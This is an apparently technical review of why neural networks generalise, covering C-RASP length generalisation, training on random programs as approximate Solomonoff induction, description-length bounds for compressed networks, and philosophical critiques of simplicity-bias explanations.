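*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaces RASP-L with a precisely defined language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. It proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program, assuming an idealised form of learning. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), this means that transformers trained on longer and longer inputs all converge to the same algorithm. Because the proof assumes idealised learning, it does not show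 that gradient descent will find that algorithm.

Whether a task has a C-RASP program also depends on the details of the architecture. For example, C-RASP has no program for recognising strings that consist of an even number of a's if the network gets no information about positions, but it has one if the network gets a signal that repeats at regular intervals.

Experiments agree well with the theory. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that trained transformers generalised on the algorithmic tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on the others. Transformers can in principle do all of these tasks, so limits on what they can express do not explain the difference. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks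 with a C-RASP program, but fell on the others as the strings grew longer.

The theorem requires only that a program exist, whereas the original conjecture also required it to be short. The theorem is therefore better evidence that networks prefer one type of program than that they prefer short ones. Program length might still determine how long the training inputs need to be, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a proof that no algorithm can calculate this length for every C-RASP task. For a restricted version of the language, the best possible guarantee on the length grows exponentially, although real transformers often generalise quite quickly.

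### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to predict as Solomonoff's universal prior does. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the values on it, jump and print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The networks saw only the output and had to predict each symbol from the ones before it. With unlimited data and perfect training, a large enough network would make the same predictions as a version of the universal prior that includes only programs within these limits.

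Nobody could calculate the ideal predictions, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal loss. They took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and calculated the loss from the probability of drawing the remaining instructions. All the networks did better than this limit, which is impressive because they had only the program's output, while the limit was calculated from the program itself. But the ideal predictor adds up the weights of all programs that print the same sequence, and some of these may be much shorter than the one used. The limit could therefore be far above the ideal loss, so the result does not show how close the networks came to the ideal.

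The results were clearer on simpler data, in which each symbol's probability depended on a varying number of the symbols just before it. The researchers could compute the best possible predictions for this data, and their largest transformer matched them, but only at the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, did much better.

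Larger networks predicted the output of random programs better, and networks made more errors when the underlying program was longer. Both findings fit the comparison with Solomonoff induction. Transformers trained only on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

Even a network that is close to the ideal predictor on average can be far from it on a particular program. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total loss on typical training data is η bits above the ideal predictor's. On a source with prior weight w, its extra squared error can be of the order of η/w. If η is 0.001 and the source has a 20-bit program, η/w is about 1,000, while the ideal predictor's total error on that source is at most about 14. For example, the predictor may guess at random after an opening that hardly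 ever occurs in training, which barely affects its average loss. The regret bound for the universal prior therefore need not hold for a network that approximates it well on average. Li and Teng also show that the guarantee for a rare group of tasks improves if the group makes up a larger share of the training data.

### Learning which programs to train on

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, the generator, which learns to write the programs whose output the first network, the learner, trains on. The generator gets a reward if an output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Programs the learner has already mastered barely push the weights, and random noise pushes them in an unrelated direction, so neither earns much reward. A penalty keeps the generator close to a fixed distribution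 that favours short programs, as the universal prior does.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and DNA. It had not trained on any of these, although the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation. Learners that trained on programs from the fixed distribution improved much more slowly.

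The fixed distribution does poorly because even very short programs are rare in it. One program that prints the powers of three has six instructions. There are 19 possible symbols at each step, including the one that ends the program, so this program turns up about once in 900 million draws. A sample of 164 million programs from the fixed distribution contained none that printed powers, squares, cubes or Fibonacci numbers. The generator produced programs for all of these within about 500 rounds of training.

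Weighting programs by length alone was therefore not enough. The learner needed programs chosen for what it could learn next, much as gradient descent on parity needs easier terms to build on. Some knowledge of the target also helps, since training on artificial grammars, which resemble language, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images and sound. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so the results may not hold for large ones. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) also searches for programs that generate useful training data, but starts from 28 rules that people wrote.

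Running a program seems to be easier for a network than finding one. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to run random, meaningless programs step by step. It then correctly ran programs that people had written, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic problems. The program was part of the input, so the network did not have to infer it from examples.

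### Finding the shortest network

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that, among networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description generalises when a simple program generated the labels. They select this network by definition rather than relying on training to favour short descriptions. Their programming language has whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, conditions and loops with a fixed range.

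They first turn the program into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes a unit, and each statement becomes a few layers. For example, if R is the ReLU function, then R(x + 1) + R(x − 1) − 2R(x) is 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number, so three units can test whether a variable is zero. The network cannot loop, so it contains a copy of a loop's layers for every possible repetition. Its description stays short because the description language has a symbol for "repeat this block k times".

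The rest of the proof is a counting argument like the one behind Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem. If the network built from the program has a description of s symbols, the number of networks with descriptions this short is at most exponential in s. The shortest network that fits the data must be one of them, because the one built from the program fits too. For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the number of examples needed for an error below ε is about

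L³V² ln B / ε,

times a constant that the paper does not specify.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is a program that recognises prime numbers up to N, with 11 statements, 9 variables and B = N². The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N. If the constant in the theorem is 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes about 300 million examples for numbers up to a million, which is useless because there are more examples than numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, it takes about 600 million examples, or 0.06% of the numbers. If a small share of the labels is wrong, the shortest network that fits the data has to list the exceptions, and they prove that its error grows roughly in proportion to that share.

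Nobody could train the networks in the proof. For primes up to a million, the program has three nested loops, and the construction copies each about a trillion times, so the innermost layers appear about 10³⁶ times. These networks count as simple only because of the symbol for repetition. Ordinary training has no equivalent, because it adjusts every layer separately. Chatterjee and Sudijono state that their theorem does not cover gradient methods and gives no practical way to find the shortest network.

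For small networks, it is possible to search for short descriptions. Nur Lan and colleagues did this for recurrent networks using genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter networks and keep the best. Lan, Matan Abudy and colleagues later reported that a description-length objective selects exactly correct solutions, while standard penalties on the weights lead training away from them. One likely reason is that exact solutions can need large weights. In Chatterjee and Sudijono's construction for primes up to 1,000, some weights are about two million. Writing down such a weight takes 21 bits, but it adds about four trillion to a penalty on squared weights.

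In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu used gradient descent with a description-length objective on ARC, a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the task is to find the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. They trained a new network to compress each puzzle, using only that puzzle as data, and solved some of them this way. Training can therefore sometimes find a useful rule by shortening a description, even from a handful of examples. This does not work reliably, since transformers trained with Shaw and colleagues' penalty did not find the short solution for parity.

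## From short descriptions to accuracy on new data: bounds and their assumptions

Even if training does find short descriptions, we still need a reason to expect them to be accurate on new inputs. Part of the reason is a simple theorem that a network with a short description and few errors on a large training sample will probably make few errors on new examples from the same source. The theorem does not establish whether such a network exists for a given task, and researchers disagree about how much it explains given this gap.

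### The description-length bound

Suppose someone chooses a single model before seeing any data. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and its training error is its share of mistakes on n independent examples. If the sample happens to be easy, the training error will be lower than the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that it is lower by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples, the probability that it is lower by more than one percentage point is below 1 in 20,000.

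But training chooses the model after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all candidates at once. To arrange this, we write every model in a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A series of coin tosses can begin with at most one such codeword, so the weights 2⁻ᴸ of all the codewords add up to at most 1. If we accept a total failure probability of δ, we can allow a model of L bits the share δ × 2⁻ᴸ. Setting Hoeffding's expression equal to this share and solving for t gives

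true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every model, including the one that training returns.

For a 10,000-bit model at 95% confidence, L ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, for a total of 6,934. With a million examples, the square root is 0.059, so the true error is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error. With 50,000 examples, the limit rises to about 26 points. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% would add only about 11 to the total, so the confidence level hardly affects the bound.

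When a network makes no training errors, as is often the case for large networks, a sharper version of the bound applies. A model with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Dividing up δ as before bounds the true error by (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

| Description length | Examples | Largest gap, any training error | Largest true error, no training errors |
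|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 50,000 | 8.3 points | 1.4% |
| 1,000 bits | 1 million | 1.9 points | 0.07% |
| 10,000 bits | 50,000 | 26 points | 14% |
| 10,000 bits | 1 million | 5.9 points | 0.7% |
| 100,000 bits | 50,000 | 83 points | No guarantee |
| 100,000 bits | 1 million | 19 points | 6.9% |

The proof does not assume that the labels have a pattern, so the bound also holds for random labels, but there it is useless. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to specify. A network that reproduces them from the images is a description of them, so it can hardly be shorter, and at that length the bound on the error rate is above 100%.

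The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that new examples come from the same source. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues that joined digits to vehicles, the rule "look at the digit" is short and fits the training data. The bound guarantees that this rule works on more such pictures, but it does not cover pictures in which the digits no longer match the vehicles.

The code must also be chosen before anyone looks at the training data. Otherwise one could train a network first and then design a code that describes it in one bit.

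### How far real networks compress

Networks stored in the ordinary way are much too long for the bound to be useful. The reduced Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1.6 million weights, or 53 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the bound would allow a gap of 1,900 percentage points. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes a remedy, which is to train a network by any method, compress it, and use the compressed file's size in the formula. Turning a file into a prefix code only requires stating its length first, which adds about 27 bits to a 10,000-bit file.

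The architecture need not count towards the length if nobody chose it by looking at the training data. In practice, researchers have tried many architectures on the same few image datasets, so it may have to count. That would add little to the length. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that 280 characters of code can specify a nearly state-of-the-art vision architecture, which is only 2,240 bits even at 8 bits per character.

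In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed image classifiers by restricting training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounding the results to a few values. This works because a network can learn a task without setting all its weights independently or precisely. Wilson reports that, for a network with millions of weights, they guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence.

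This figure does not translate directly into a file size. With no training errors, the simple formula would require a description of about 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. But Lotfi and colleagues used a more refined type of bound, PAC-Bayes, which covers a distribution of networks instead of one. It replaces L with a measure of how far this distribution is from a prior fixed in advance. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the bound does not count the bits needed to specify one of them, much as in the volume arguments. The prior can also draw on other data, so a tight bound can result as much from a good prior as from a short code. Goldblum and colleagues note that several earlier studies tuned their priors to particular data sets.

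The bounds need further changes for language models, because log loss, on which these models are trained, has no upper limit and neighbouring words in a text are not independent. Mixing a small uniform probability into the model's predictions limits the loss. For instance, if a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits. Wilson reports that in 2024 Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for models with billions of weights, and that in 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues showed that such bounds are consistent with the known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss.

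These results don't require a language model to be a short program. Suppose a model has a billion weights, compresses to 2 bits per weight, and is trained on a trillion tokens. Its description is 2 billion bits long, but there are 500 tokens for every bit. If we could treat the tokens as independent, the square root in the bound would be only 0.026. The bound depends on the length of the description relative to the amount of data, so a model could satisfy it while consisting of a huge number of separate rules.

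### The case that compression explains deep learning

Goldblum and colleagues argue that deep learning works because real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks are biased towards it. To support the claim about data, they use trained networks to compress labels. As in minimum description length, the total length is the length of the network plus the length of the encoded labels, with shorter codewords for labels to which the network assigns higher probability. Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If the network's average loss is half a bit per label, the encoded labels take only 25,000 bits, so any network shorter than about 141,000 bits compresses the labels.

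They achieved such savings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried. They also prove that when 50,000 labels are random, a 10,000-bit network can almost never reduce the average loss by more than about 0.2 bits from the 3.3 bits of a uniform guess. The labels in these datasets are therefore unlike the patternless majority in the counting argument.

To show that the networks' preference is general, they took tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not the case here. The networks still predicted well, and the description-length bounds came close to the measured test errors. This is good evidence that training found compressible solutions outside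 the domain the architecture was designed for, but it does not show that training found them because they were compressible.

They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave more probability to the simple sequences. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text, so this preference could come from its training data. Versions of the older GPT-2 with random weights also gave more probability to sequences that repeat a short pattern.

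If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best, naming that model takes about 27 bits. The bound then allows a gap of about 2.4 percentage points between its test accuracy and its accuracy on new data, at 99% confidence. Goldblum and colleagues give 3.4 points, which is more than their own formula yields. The small gap helps explain why years of competition on the same test sets have not made the scores meaningless.

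Wilson concludes that the random-label experiment never required a new theory. Classical capacity bounds are looser for a network that can fit noise, whereas this bound depends only on the solution that training finds. Wilson adds that enlarging a network can strengthen its bias towards compressible solutions. Larger networks often reach a similar training error with a shorter compressed description, which tightens the bound.

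Wilson also applies this explanation to networks that fit a mixture of correct and wrong labels, but here the bound is too loose. Suppose a random 10% of a million training labels are wrong in a two-class task. Specifying which ones takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a network that fits them all needs at least 469,000 bits. The bound then cannot guarantee an error below about a third, although the error on new labels from the same source could be close to 10%. The bound correctly gets weaker as noise increases, but it doesn't explain why memorising the noise does so little harm.

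### Sizes of classes and lengths of single models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind invoke Occam's razor without a theorem connecting the training procedure's preference for smooth functions or short descriptions to accuracy. The classical guarantee does not fill this gap, because it depends on the capacity of a set of functions, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single function that the learner picks.

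A small set of functions generalises because there are few chances for one to fit the data by luck, however complicated the functions are. Suppose someone generates 1,000 patternless functions and fixes the list before seeing the data. Choosing the best of them is as safe as choosing the best of 1,000 short programs, because 10 bits are enough to identify either choice. Counting parameters is no substitute for counting functions, since the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter but can fit any labels on suitably chosen points if α has enough digits.

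Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, agree that the classical theory limits how large a set of classifiers may be but doesn't determine which set of that size to choose. They show that we can take any set of yes-or-no classifiers, pick an arbitrary pattern of inputs, and reverse every classifier's answers on that pattern without changing the set's capacity. Straight-line rules therefore get the same guarantee before and after their answers are scrambled in this way.

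Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the compression bounds are the missing theorem. These bounds apply to individual models and are informative for real networks. But they are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and whether they are depends on the task. Lotfi and colleagues justify assuming compressibility by citing the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data, which is the kind of assumption at issue. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that Wilson's theorem is essentially a classical result, from a method that sorts models into classes and accepts a worse fit in exchange for a simpler class.

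This seems right about why the bounds are tight, but it understates what they prove. Once someone has fixed a code and found a short network with few training errors, the guarantee follows without any assumption that the world is simple. The classical theory needs a similar fact about the task, because a small set of functions is useless if none of them fits. Neither theory explains why a good fit was available within the limit. For the compression bounds, we can at least check afterwards whether one was, by compressing the network.

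A small set of functions guarantees a small generalisation gap before training starts. Training a large network may produce a function with a short description or a long one, so the bound based on description length can be calculated only afterwards. This bound also gives only a sufficient condition. Some networks generalise well although nobody has found a short enough code for them, and the bound doesn't explain why they do.

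### Dependence on the language

The new accounts also face the problem that description length depends on the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any fact about a single model's simplicity depends on the encoding. Since one can devise a language to suit any set of preferences, saying that a learner has a simplicity bias in some language explains nothing. The invariance theorem does not solve this problem, because its constant can exceed the length of the network's whole description.

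The bound is valid even though it depends on the choice of language. Any language fixed in advance gives a correct guarantee, and a learner unsure which of 1,000 languages to use can combine them all by putting a 10-bit label in front of each description. With a million examples, ten more bits barely change the bound. Musat's norm bound also suggests a language in which length is tied to the network rather than chosen arbitrarily, since a looped transformer with a small weight norm can be converted into a short program.

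The problem is more serious for the explanation. If trained networks have short descriptions in the code that Lotfi and colleagues designed for them, we know that this code suits these networks on these tasks, but not that it approximates a universal measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg makes this objection to Mingard and colleagues' comparison with Solomonoff's prior. He regards their match between networks and Lempel-Ziv compression as a starting point, and thinks we still have to find out which kinds of data this bias suits.

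### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why a simplicity bias would suit the tasks people give to networks, but they endorse none of them.

One assumption is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that nothing more fundamental can justify this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe, and they note that using it here risks circular reasoning. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but then we can't also use the world's simplicity to explain that success.

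The way people collect data may also make it simpler. For CIFAR-10, people chose ten classes, selected photographs that clearly show one object, and reduced them to the same size. Such choices can make patterns easier to find without anyone adding patterns to the pixels by hand. This explanation works less well for language models, whose training text comes from the internet with much less preparation.

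The third possibility is to give up on a general principle and study each domain separately. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have characteristic statistics, including regularities that recur across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. They might not call this a bias towards simplicity. In a 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues report that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images, but less suitable for tasks such as learning from tables.

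That last finding is compatible with the result from Goldblum and colleagues, whose image networks did well on tables. A network can do much better than guessing, and have a short enough description to guarantee it, even if another bias would do better still. The local approach also fits the evidence on parity and on length generalisation, where success depended on what was short in an architecture's own language. But it needs a new explanation for each kind of data, and so loses much of the appeal of Solomonoff's theory.

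### Measuring length from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data sets share simple structure, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". We cannot answer this from past success, because the counting argument applies to whole problems as well as to single inputs. They propose asking which competing predictors a learner could obtain, instead of looking for simplicity in the data.

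Their version of Solomonoff's predictor reads the information already available from its second input tape, q. Let M_q(x) be the probability that random programs with access to q give to the data x. A rival is a predictor with code p, and it gives the data probability ν(x). If we added the rival's code to the tape, the learner would give the data some other probability, M_pq(x). The information that p adds about the data is the resulting reduction in the learner's log loss:

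I = log₂ (M_pq(x) / M_q(x)).

Their main theorem is that, for every data string x, the learner's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most I plus a constant. The proof extends the dominance argument for the universal prior. A learner with p on its tape can run the rival's code using a short fixed instruction, so M_pq(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ν(x). The excess loss, or regret, is log₂ (ν(x) / M_q(x)). Replacing ν(x) with M_pq(x) turns this into I and can lower it by at most a constant, which gives the bound.

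Suppose the learner's total loss on a year of weather records would be 10,000 bits, or 9,400 bits if it also had a rival forecaster's code. The rival's advantage over the learner is then at most 600 bits plus the constant. A fuller version of the theorem also subtracts from this bound the information that is on the learner's tape but not in the rival's code.

On its own, this result is nearly true by definition, because a rival can't make much better use of its own code than an ideal learner could. A second theorem makes it more informative. If an r-bit design program with access to the tape and to random numbers writes the rival's code, the code contains on average at most r bits, plus a constant, of information about the data beyond what is on the tape. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million.

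The theory therefore replaces an assumption about the world with the assumption that everything people do to design a predictor is a computable process. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove the more traditional result that, if a computable source generates the data and has a short description given the tape, the learner does nearly as well as the best possible predictor. They consider this result weaker because the source is not guaranteed to have such a description, since the tape's contents limit the predictors we can write but not the environments we may meet.

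The tape also partly resolves the objection about languages. A learner that has a Python interpreter can store it on the tape and run it with a short instruction, so the original machine no longer determines whether Python programs are short. But some machine still has to read the tape, and the constants in the theorems depend on it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing one that makes these constants small. That seems reasonable, but it is still a choice, and the contents of the tape now largely determine which programs are short, as the choice of language did before.

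### The ideal learner and actual networks

The theorem shows that no predictor people could plausibly write would do much better than the ideal learner in total log loss. It does not guarantee that the learner will be accurate. If no such predictor can forecast next year's share prices, the learner may fail too. If some such predictor succeeds at a task, the learner must do nearly as well, so we need only assume that someone could write a program for the task. The theory still does not explain why frogs can be recognised from photographs. Like the original regret bound, the guarantee covers only log loss, not the number of mistakes.

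The guarantee depends on how the learner receives earlier data. Suppose it has seen a long string of zeros. If the zeros are part of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it gives to a 1 approaches zero as the string grows. If they are instead on its tape when it starts a new sequence, that probability stays above a fixed positive value, because the learner is now compared with predictors, such as "always 1", that are scored only on the new data. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's data or weights as the tape when studying what it learns next, but the earlier data then count as background, not as part of the network's prediction record.

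An ideal learner of this kind could still help diagnose errors. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the background, so they misclassify a water bird photographed on land. If the ideal learner would make the same mistake with the same information, better training methods won't help, and the classifier needs different data. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so for now it only helps us state the question more precisely.

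The theorem does not directly prove anything about actual networks. Its guarantee would apply to a network only if the network's total loss stayed within a modest number of bits of every obtainable predictor's, and nobody has shown this for any trained network. The ideal learner also has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues count a predictor as obtainable if a short program could find it, however long the search took, but for a real network the search is most of the difficulty, as the experiments on parity show.

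Ebtekar and colleagues cite Buzaglo and colleagues' work on wide networks that copy narrow ones, and Jacot's work on circuits, for possible sources of a nearly universal bias. They leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs, and whether practical training minimises the quantity in Jacot's theorem. They also do not think that the success of networks trained on the output of random programs settles the question. By the counting argument, those training data allow any behaviour on unseen inputs, so part of that success must come from a bias the networks had before training.
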